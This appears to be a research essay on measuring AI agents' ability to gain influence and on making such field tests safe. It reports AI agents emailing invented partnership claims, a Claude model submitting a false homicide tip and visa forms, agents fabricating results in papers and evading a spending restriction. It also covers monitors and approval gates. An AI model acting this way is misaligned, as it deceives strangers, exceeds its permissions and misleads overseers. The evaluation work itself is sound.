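CSIS uses an image of ladders and gates to explain why the same model can be harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder represents the actor's resources, including money, expertise, staff, authority and a way to reach people. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI adds others. For example, a model can write endless propaganda, but it can't give the sender an audience that trusts them.

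In the five-stage route, how much a better model helps an actor can depend greatly on how many stages the actor has already completed. Suppose an actor has a 50% chance at each stage, and a new model raises the chance of finding customers to 80%. For someone starting from nothing, the chance of completing the route rises from 3.1% to 5%, a gain of about two percentage points. For an established company that has already completed the other four stages, it rises from 50% to 80%, a gain sixteen times as large.

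CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. To measure influence, a tester could give the same agent $1,000 and no reputation in one trial, a shop with regular customers in another, and a job advising an official in a third. The tester should keep the results separate, because an average would not show what the agent can do from any one of these starting positions.

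A role in an institution can give an AI more influence than money. If officials usually accept an adviser's recommendations, an AI in that role may change decisions without earning money or persuading strangers. One threshold in Anthropic's policy takes position into account. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. The threshold is meant to address sabotage, but the same approach would suit influence, because a moderately skilled model in a central position may need more scrutiny than a highly skilled one with no access.

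The ladder image has a weakness when the outcome is influence itself. In most of CSIS's examples, an actor climbs towards one specified harm. An agent that gains money or allies can reach further and starts its next attempt from a stronger position, so a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. OpenAI already plans to reassess a model when its deployment conditions change significantly, for example when users gain the ability to train it further. An agent's acquiring a large bank balance or a position close to a decision-maker would be a good reason to do the same.

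### Choosing a proxy

A proxy gives useful warning only if it rises before the dangerous ability it stands for. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't count on this. The ability may follow the proxy before the next test is run, or something else, such as a better set of tools, may make both appear at once. The Remote Labor Index seems to have risen early enough so far, since scores have climbed steeply while agents' own businesses still lose money. But someone who checked it once a year could have seen the score go from 2.5% to about 40% between one test and the next.

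A good proxy is also hard to train for directly. A simulated bank balance is easy to train for, because a program computes it and a developer can use it as a reward. The model may then learn the simulation's quirks without getting better at business. Paid freelance work is harder to train for this way, because evaluators have to judge many different kinds of results. Developers will still train models for freelance work because they want models that can do it, but this is a problem only if scores rise faster than the models' actual skill at the work.

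The most neglected requirement is checking test scores against results in the field. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. Testers who want to use a proxy for influence similarly need to compare its scores with what agents achieve among real customers, officials or supporters.

| Proxy | Does it rise early? | Is it hard to train for? | Has anyone checked it in the field? |
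|---|---|---|---|
| Balance in a simulated business | Probably | No | Slightly, and the rankings differed |
| Change of opinion after one conversation | Unclear | No | Not against lasting support |
| Remote Labor Index | Probably | Partly | It uses real jobs, but no known check against income |
| METR's time horizon | Probably | Partly | Against delegated work, with large gaps |
| Correct forms in a copy of a registry | Probably | No | No known check |

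The Remote Labor Index does best on these criteria, but only for the part of earning that comes after a client has agreed to hire. To check whether its scores predict income, a tester could rank several models by score and then let each look for freelance work under the same conditions. Three models would be too few, because an index unrelated to income would still put them in the right order one time in six by chance. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120.

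## How can the measurement itself do harm?

To find out whether a proxy predicts anything, testers have to let agents deal with real customers, officials or supporters, most of whom never agreed to take part in research. A tester can reset a sandbox after an agent makes a mistake, but in a field study somebody may have spent an hour on a pointless application, or changed their mind because of a story a language model made up. These harms fall on individuals, on the offices and firms that have to answer the agent, and on communities whose members need to trust one another. If the agent keeps what it gains, the wider public may be harmed as well.

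### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 of these posts, without telling anyone that language models had written the replies.

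*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' extended abstract, explains that they used a real forum because many earlier studies of AI persuasion relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. This left it unclear how far the results applied to ordinary life. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI and compared the results with those of the forum's human users.

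| Version | What the model worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers left out 583 replies to posts that were later deleted, and excluding them could have inflated the success rates. But even if none of those posts would have produced a delta, the AI accounts would still have succeeded about 6.6% of the time, assuming the three groups were about the same size. That is more than twice the human rate, so the AI accounts do seem to have been persuasive.

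It is less clear what made the accounts persuasive. According to a statement by the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Someone persuaded by a survivor's account of an assault may be deferring to experience rather than to an argument. The abstract doesn't give the number of replies that relied on an invented identity, so the effect of the lies can't be separated from the effect of the arguments. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat the 18% as the success rate of an honest agent.

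The profiles were intrusive too. For the personalised version, a language model read up to 100 of the author's recent posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. This version did about one percentage point better than the generic one, a difference well within chance. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from profiling, which makes the null result less useful.

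### The defence and the replies

The moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impractical, that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They also thought the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

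The researchers were probably right that disclosure would have spoiled the experiment. The forum banned AI comments, so moderators would have removed labelled replies before they could persuade many people.

This explains why the researchers didn't tell each user, but not why they didn't ask the moderators, who could have agreed to a study without announcing its dates. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the team is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. The team might well have refused a study with invented rape victims, but that didn't justify failing to ask. A commenter on the article borrowed an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok that when a plan works only in secret, the people behind it can still ask others whether they accept that type of secret.

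The checks for harm were also weaker than they sound. If a researcher read every comment before it went out, a researcher approved the ones that falsely claimed the writer had survived a rape. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent is "low risk".

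The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study in advance. When the moderators complained, a university commission investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. But it judged the risks minimal and the insights important, and told the moderators that it had no power to block publication. The university later said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

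Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thinks the experiment harmed the forum as well as the people in it, because members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part. The AI accounts replied to only 1,061 posts, but any user may now wonder whether any reply came from a bot. Real assault survivors are also easier to disbelieve.

Some readers of Retraction Watch's article, however, thought the trust had been misplaced from the start, since bots were already common on Reddit. The experiment offers some support for this view, because no user raised the concern that AI had written the accounts' comments. Learning about a risk can help people protect themselves. But the researchers could have warned the forum about bots without adding more, and suspicion doesn't help much if users can't tell which replies to suspect.

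### Other people's working hours

Agents can also burden people without persuading them of anything. While the AI Village agents were trying to reduce poverty and promote a game they had made, the Claude agents attempted to send about 300 emails. According to Tekofsky, most contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or about who had adopted the game. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist.

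So the agents' incompetence limited the harm. A better agent with the same instructions might have found 300 real addresses and told more plausible lies. A careless trial harms outsiders more as agents become more capable. Testers therefore can't assume that a trial that did little damage with last year's model is safe to repeat with this year's.

In another trial, the agents designed their own experiment and recruited 39 people. The organisers had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. The experiment had no control condition, so the participants' answers could not have shown much.

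In December 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and they decided to email people their thanks. One recipient, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, responded with a furious public post. He was angry at the AI industry as a whole and found thanks from one of its machines insulting. A tester who counted only the seconds it takes to delete an unwanted email would have missed this harm.

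Tekofsky defends the Village by arguing that narrow benchmarks can't show what agents do with a computer, the internet and an open-ended goal, and that the public needs to know this before agents become much more capable. Tekofsky concedes that the organisers could have foreseen all these problems, but thinks their severity is hard to predict. The organisers responded with the ban on unsolicited messages that later restricted the second fundraiser.

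The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that Mona, the agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, was using up the time of police and suppliers who had not signed up for an experiment. His complaint is most convincing for the extra work that an agent's mistakes create. If an agent sends in a faulty application or tries to change an order at the last minute, an official or a supplier has to sort it out, and Andon Labs does not pay for that time. The complaint is less convincing for routine dealings, because the café is a real business. The police would have had to process its application for outdoor seating whoever had sent it, and a wholesaler that sells 6,000 napkins makes money on them.

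Research on institutions caused the same trouble before AI agents existed. In 2021, researchers at Princeton University emailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled requests for personal data under Californian and European privacy law. Some of the emails cited a legal deadline for replying. Many recipients ran small sites, thought the message was the first step towards a lawsuit, and worried about it or paid for legal advice. The principal investigator, Jonathan Mayer, apologised, ended the study and promised to delete the responses.

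Two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested whether the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, would notice deliberately flawed changes to its code. When this became widely known in April 2021, Linux developers stopped accepting contributions from the university and re-examined more than 400 earlier ones, most of which turned out to be fine. The researchers had sent only a handful of flawed changes, so the volunteers spent far more time rechecking code afterward than they had spent on the experiment itself.

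Ethics boards at both universities had decided that these studies were not research on human subjects, because they were about websites' procedures and a project's review process. But people answered the emails and reviewed the code. A study of how an AI agent fares with banks or permit offices could avoid ethics review for the same reason. A company testing its own model usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval, since the American rules mainly cover federally funded research and research on regulated products such as drugs.

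The burden also grows with the precision testers want. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. If the agent sends emails that each take a stranger two minutes to read and dismiss, the test uses 100 hours of other people's time. If it submits permit applications that each take an official 20 minutes, the test uses 1,000 hours, or 25 full working weeks. A benchmark with simulated officials can run the same number of attempts using only the tester's resources.

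### Tests that reached the police

The organisers of the café and the Village at least intended their agents to deal with outsiders. Anthropic's models have also affected outsiders in tests unrelated to influence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and accessing restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

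On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. Haiku's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

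The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and then found it in the site's records. They called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when reviewers discovered them. The New York Times also reported visa applications, but the passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) doesn't give a number.

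Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair as a description of what happened, but the impact was minimal partly because a spam filter blocked the tip. If the tip had got through, a detective might have looked for a witness who did not exist, or a family might have heard that there was news. Testers have to decide whether to run a test before they know how it will turn out, so they should judge it by what could plausibly go wrong.

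Anthropic says that Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible to complete in many of the cases, in a statement translated in Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Models with impossible tasks sometimes pursue strategies that nobody intended, and on the live internet these can waste the time of people outside the test. Other testers have had this problem too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

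Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, these evaluations can't harm strangers in this way, but Anthropic also can't use them to see how real people and offices respond to an agent.

### When the test succeeds

A failed trial is fairly easy to end, but a successful one leaves the agent with money, followers or contracts, and somebody has to decide what happens to them. Vending-Bench resets the bank balance after every run. Andon Market, however, has a lease, employees and suppliers. If Andon Labs ended that trial, the staff would lose their jobs there and the company would still owe rent. The more successful the shop, the more people would depend on it and the more money Andon Labs would lose by closing it. Testers who profit from an agent's success have a conflict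 of interest when deciding whether to end the trial.

Money is the easiest gain to reverse, provided the tester knows who paid it and can offer refunds. But if an agent took customers away from a neighbouring shop, refunding those customers would not compensate the shop. Contracts are harder to reverse because they give the other side rights and expectations. A supplier that has bought stock for a regular order can lose money when a study ends on schedule.

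Reputation and persuasion are even harder to undo. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. The accounts are now suspended, so nobody can use that reputation, but suspending them doesn't reverse the changes of mind. If the three groups were of similar size, about 70 people awarded the AI a delta. Each would have to work out whether the argument still holds without the person who supposedly made it. Deleting the replies could make this harder, because these people could no longer check what convinced them.

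Delay makes every kind of gain harder to reverse. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about a single false form. In that time, an agent's holdings would grow by about 41% at a rate of 3% a week, and would triple at 10% a week. By then, the agent might have spent some of the money or used it to win further contracts, making its original gains hard to trace.

Methods are probably the hardest thing to take back. The Zurich abstract includes a diagram of how the system selected and posted its replies. The experiment also produced hundreds of replies matched with their results, and a developer could use such records to train a more persuasive model. The researchers had already trained one of their three versions on successful human replies. That version did worse than the other two, so it poses little danger, but someone with more data might do better. When the researchers withdrew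 public access to their preliminary findings, Retraction Watch replaced the link with a copy it had downloaded.

A business trial creates records of the same kind, such as which offers won customers and which arguments got a discount from a wholesaler. A developer could use them to train an honest or a manipulative sales agent. Publishing only the totals would keep the methods private, but outside researchers couldn't read the logs, which are often more informative.

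### The cost of not knowing

Even if assessors never run field studies, companies, campaigners and fraudsters will still expose people to persuasive and commercially active agents, and they have less reason to publish what they learn. The Zurich accounts posted for four months and no user said they suspected AI was involved, so someone with worse intentions could presumably have done the same. Platforms and lawmakers who wait for such a campaign to be discovered may learn of it too late to do much about it.

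Social scientists have long accepted some deception for this kind of reason. In the early 2000s, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names that sounded white received 50% more calls than otherwise similar applicants with names that sounded Black. The study took up recruiters' time without their consent, but each employer had only a few applications to read. Asking permission would have changed the behaviour the economists wanted to measure, and asking employers about discrimination would probably not have revealed it.

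The Zurich researchers could make part of the same argument, since people who know about a persuasion test may react differently. But reading a false CV at work is a smaller imposition than being moved by a false account of rape, and the economists had no moderators to ask on the recruiters' behalf. The economists were also studying the details they invented, by varying the names and comparing the results, whereas the invented identities in Zurich interfered with the measurement.

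Whether a study is justified depends on how much it adds, not just on how important its subject is. By the time the Zurich experiment began, laboratory studies had found that language models could match or surpass human persuaders, as its abstract acknowledges. The experiment filled a real gap by adding evidence about people who were neither paid nor aware of being observed. But much of that value was lost when the researchers decided not to publish, and they might have been able to publish if they had asked the moderators first.

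Contact with real people is justified only when the tester needs to learn how those people respond. The Zurich researchers needed people who could change their minds, and a trial of permit applications needs a real permit office to measure how often officials approve them. Anthropic was not trying to learn how the Philadelphia police handle tips, so a copy of the form on a private server would have shown just as well that Haiku was ready to invent a sighting, without adding a false witness account to the records of a murder.

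## How could a study of influence be both informative and safe to run?

Studying influence often requires learning how real people respond, so a private copy of a form isn't enough. The most developed method for testing agents outside a sandbox is what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluation, which they used in their iPhone app experiment. An agent attempts a long, messy task in a real setting, once or a few times, and the evaluators judge it mainly by reading its logs.

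Kapoor and colleagues define the method by five loose criteria. The agent works among live users, services or platforms. The task would take a person days or weeks. There are few tasks, often just one. Humans may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The evaluators rely more on logs than on an average score. A project can qualify without meeting all five, and Kapoor and colleagues count a run in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* in a sandbox.

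The main benefit of studying one long run is a better view of what an agent can do at its best. A benchmark task has to be precise enough for a program to grade, and developers can train models on tasks that precise, so scores can overstate ability. A benchmark can also understate ability, for example when a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) stops an agent that could have done everything else. A person can solve the CAPTCHAs by hand in one long run, which would be impractical across hundreds of benchmark tasks.

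When a test measures influence, it is harder to tell which obstacles are irrelevant, because finding a person to sign a form or act as a director is part of the ability being tested.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that the method has several limits. Other researchers can't reproduce a run exactly. Differences in luck between runs can be larger than differences in ability between models, so the method is poor at ranking models. Human help makes it harder to separate the agent's achievement from the helpers'. The internet also changes, so the same task a year later is a different test. A single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen, so they recommend also reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts where testers can afford it.

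### What later CRUX work added

CRUX's July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), made the method more rigorous. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two papers that were finished but not yet public. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they settled on weak ideas early and never started over.

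Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators predicted the results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen. Written forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. The team also listed every intervention, including a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite unreadable drafts, and repeated one experiment with a different model and framework. Its core members disclosed that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A company that tests its own model in a shop should disclose its comparable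 interest in the results.

Later evidence shows why testers should not rely on an agent's own account. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories set conditions for follow-ups to their own work. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met every condition. An integrity check failed 114 of them, mostly because they reported work that never happened or gave numbers that contradicted the records. If an agent reports that it has won a supplier's loyalty, the tester should ask the supplier.

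A shadow evaluation could test part of an agent's capacity for influence without contacting any outsiders. Someone who had just spent months getting a planning permit could give an agent the facts as they stood at the start, then judge its letters and its choice of whom to approach. This would test the agent's judgement about people, but it wouldn't show whether the planning officer would have said yes.

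### Replaying real records

Replays also avoid contact with outsiders. Andon Labs, which used this method for the radio request, copies an agent's real history up to a chosen moment and simulates everything after it. Petersson reports that agents seem much less suspicious of these replays than of ordinary simulations, especially in the first few turns. During his talk, he asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it described itself as running a real store. Its answer is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, since a model that did might answer the same way.

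OpenAI has compared replayed conversations with models' behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how its researchers took conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they made their predictions before seeing the real rates of misbehaviour. The researchers report in a post on the study that, in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time.

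This is good evidence that replays can predict a model's next reply. After that reply, the tester must simulate people again, though real records can improve the simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) used half of 8,000 real conversations with a card-delivery service to configure its simulated customers, and kept the other half for checking. A tester could do the same with a shop's customers, but the simulated customers would still be least reliable where an agent did something no earlier agent had tried.

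Records also leave out the agent's surroundings. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had to replay agents' work without working tools because it didn't have the users' computers. Supplying real materials helps. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real instructions, tool definitions and code, and its tests' score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

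Replays are therefore best for comparing how often different models make a particular choice from the same real starting point. They cost little to run once the records exist. The people most at risk are those whose messages are in the records, since they may never have agreed to their reuse.

### A closed market with real money

A tester can study real transactions without involving strangers by setting up a market among volunteers. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. After the bargaining, people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

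Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from only one run. In two of the other runs, one visible and one hidden, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers could compare what the two models achieved for the same person with the same belongings. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more and bought one for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Everyone had Opus in the run that counted, so the random assignment cost no participant real money.

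The participants hardly noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A tester who only asked people how well an agent had served them could have missed an advantage that was clear in the prices.

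A closed market can thus show whether one model out-bargains another when everything else is equal, but not how an agent would fare with strangers. The volunteers were colleagues interested in AI experiments, AI agents did all the bargaining on both sides, and Anthropic had promised that the trades would go ahead. The agents didn't have to win over customers, and nobody could refuse to deal with an AI. A variant in which some volunteers bargained for themselves would reveal more about influence over people. The stakes were low, since the budgets totaled only $6,900 and a bad deal could leave a volunteer with little worse than an unwanted purchase, such as a snowboard.

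### Eighty small businesses for twelve weeks

A capped field trial lets agents deal with strangers but limits what they can spend. Suppose a tester sets up 80 small businesses with $2,000 each, $160,000 in all, and randomly assigns 40 to agents and 40 to people. Each agent or person gets the same kind of company, bank account and software, so the trial holds fixed what Dahl called the base of power. After twelve weeks, the tester compares the bank balances.

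Business results are very uneven, so it makes sense to compare the logarithms of the balances. If these have a standard deviation of 0.8, about two thirds of the businesses end within a factor of 2.2 of the typical one. The smallest difference the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.8 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.50

which is a factor of e^0.50, or about 1.65. If the typical human-run business ends with $2,000, the typical agent-run one would have to end with at least $3,300, or at most about $1,200, for the trial to detect the difference reliably.

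A factor of 1.65 over twelve weeks corresponds to a gap in growth of about 4.3% a week. Agents whose wealth grows by 3% a week would end only 1.27 times as rich as agents whose wealth grows by 1%. Detecting that difference would take about 180 businesses of each kind and $725,000 of capital.

On top of the capital, paying 40 people $20 an hour for 20 hours a week over 12 weeks would cost $192,000, not including models or supervision.

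Copies of one model may also make the same choices, such as all opening candle shops, which would correlate their results. A correlation of just 0.1 raises the smallest detectable factor from 1.65 to about 2.4. The tester could assign one agent and one person to each line of business in advance, but would then learn nothing about how well agents choose a business.

The tester needs to decide how to record bankruptcies before the trial starts, because zero has no logarithm. Recording one failed business as $1 lowers the typical balance of its group of 40 by about 17%, compared with the same business ending at $2,000. Recording it as $100 lowers it by only 7%. A tester who chose between these values after seeing the data could change the result.

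Even a clear result would show only how well an agent did financially, so an agent that spent $1,500 winning over a neighbourhood would look like a failure, and one that cheated its customers in the last week would look like a success. The trial also couldn't test whether an agent can gain legal standing, because every business starts with a company.

A test of winning allies is easier to add. Each agent could list 20 potential customers or suppliers, and the tester could randomly choose ten for it to approach. The share of approached people who deal with the business, minus the share among those left alone, estimates Dahl's M for being approached. If 400 people were approached and 400 left alone, and about 4% of them dealt with the businesses, the trial could detect a difference of about four percentage points. Some months later, the tester could ask those who said yes whether they still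 deal with the business and would speak up for it.

The test could hurt customers, suppliers and competing shops. The $2,000 limits only the tester's loss, since an agent with $2,000 can take $20,000 in advance orders. The tester should therefore limit what an agent can promise as well as what it can spend, and keep enough money in reserve to honour those promises.

### Watching agents already at work

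The most realistic evidence comes from agents that companies and individuals already use. Monitoring them adds no new contact with strangers, can cover years, and can reveal successes too rare to appear in any trial. A payment company might see, for example, that a few agents' accounts are growing much faster than the rest.

Monitoring can't easily show whether an agent caused its apparent influence. People may give the best agents to their most promising businesses, and a rich owner can make a mediocre agent look influential. A provider could randomly choose which users receive a new model first, then compare them with users still waiting. That would isolate the effect of the new model, but not the effect of using an agent instead of a person.

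The data are also private, and the companies that hold them have a stake in the findings. Kapoor and colleagues count a deployment as an evaluation only if somebody systematically and publicly documents the agent's role. Monitoring costs little per agent, but it means watching users and everyone their agents write to.

### What safeguards do to the result

Each safeguard changes what a study measures. Consent is the clearest example, because people who agree to deal with an AI are probably more open to it than others. A tester can reduce the distortion by asking people to agree to be approached at some point in the next three months, without saying how. The volunteers would still be unrepresentative, but they would not know which message was the test.

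If a study tells people that the agent is an AI, it measures only what the agent can achieve when people know this. That may be the more useful measure for an honest business. But the result isn't an upper limit on what an agent could achieve by hiding that it is an AI, and the tester shouldn't present it as one.

A spending cap works only if the agent can't change it, so the study should have the bank enforce the cap rather than rely on instructions to the agent. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents on a live research platform got around an experimental restriction while pursuing their tasks. An effect that had looked statistically significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from outside the agents' reach.

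A cap on holdings also cuts off the largest successes. If the 80 businesses typically end with $2,000 and their balances follow the bell curve described above, about 2% of them would pass $10,000 and together hold about 11% of all the money. A tester who stopped every business at $10,000 would protect outsiders from the most successful agents, but would not find out how large their balances could have grown.

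Requiring human approval of outgoing messages prevents harm, but it also removes evidence of the harm the agent could have done. If a reviewer blocks a false claim about a partnership, the claim deceives nobody, but the researchers don't learn whether it would have worked. The reviewer may also make the agent look more competent by stopping its clumsiest messages. Researchers can keep the blocked drafts as evidence of what the agent was inclined to do, but not of the effect the messages would have had.

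Telling the agent about the review can change its behaviour too. *agent-risk* (2026) found that announcing an approval gate to agents led to more aborted runs than replays of earlier logs had predicted, while the results with an unannounced gate matched the predictions.

Approving messages also takes a lot of time. If 40 agents each send 20 messages a day for twelve weeks, reviewing them at one minute each takes 1,120 hours. Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding a second AI that watches the first and flags problems as they happen. This would let ordinary messages through and leave the measurement mostly intact, but some harmful messages would get through too. A reasonable compromise is to require human approval for contracts, official forms and claims about identity, and to leave the rest to the monitor.

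Stopping rules can bias a study if the tester drops stopped businesses from the analysis. If every business with three complaints had to close and was then dropped, the final figures would leave out the pushiest agents, and the remaining ones would look honest and unambitious. The tester should keep stopped businesses in the analysis and record why each one was stopped and its balance that day. The tester should also fix the end date in advance, because stopping when the agents happen to be ahead exaggerates their success.

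A plan to return the agent's gains changes how both the volunteers and the agent behave. Volunteers who know they will get a refund risk nothing by saying yes, so the agent will seem more persuasive than it is. An agent that knows it will lose everything in week twelve has little reason to build anything lasting. The tester could wait until after the trial to promise refunds, but the volunteers should at least know beforehand that somebody will cover any losses.

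Notifying institutions raises the same difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple too late to affect the review, but earlier notice might have led the reviewers to look harder. For a permit office, the tester could ask a senior official to agree to a limited number of test applications without telling the staff who process them. The office would have consented but the clerks would not have, so the official should be able to stop the trial at any time and tell the staff afterwards.

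### What to report

People disagreed sharply about some early open-world evaluations because nobody had specified what the tests were measuring. When Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a good engineer would have produced. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend stating beforehand which ability a test measures and what would follow if the AI succeeded.

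A report on influence should list the help the agent received, with the time and reason for each intervention. It should also list any subsidies, including free premises, guaranteed wages, publicity, payment of the model's running costs and the use of somebody else's legal identity. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the agent earned enough to cover its costs or relied on its backers to pay them.

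The number of runs matters just as much, and the count should include abandoned ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and mention only those that were accepted. A company can report on shops just as selectively. If one shop in twenty prospers by luck, opening 80 gives the company a 98% chance of at least one success to show the press.

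A study should report failures in enough detail for readers to see whether the model, its tools or its circumstances caused them. Giving outside reviewers supervised access to the logs is safer than publishing them. How the logs should be read depends on the claim being tested. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to show a danger, in which case the main risk is missing an incident. Estimating how often something happens also requires a careful count of false alarms.

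Finally, the report should claim only what the design supports. Suppose the typical agent-run business in the twelve-week trial ends with 0.9 times the balance of the typical human-run one. With 40 businesses of each kind, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.63 to 1.28. The tester could then report that this model, given a company, a bank account and $2,000, probably had no large advantage over these people at making money in these trades over twelve weeks. The trial would not support the claim that the model can't gain influence.
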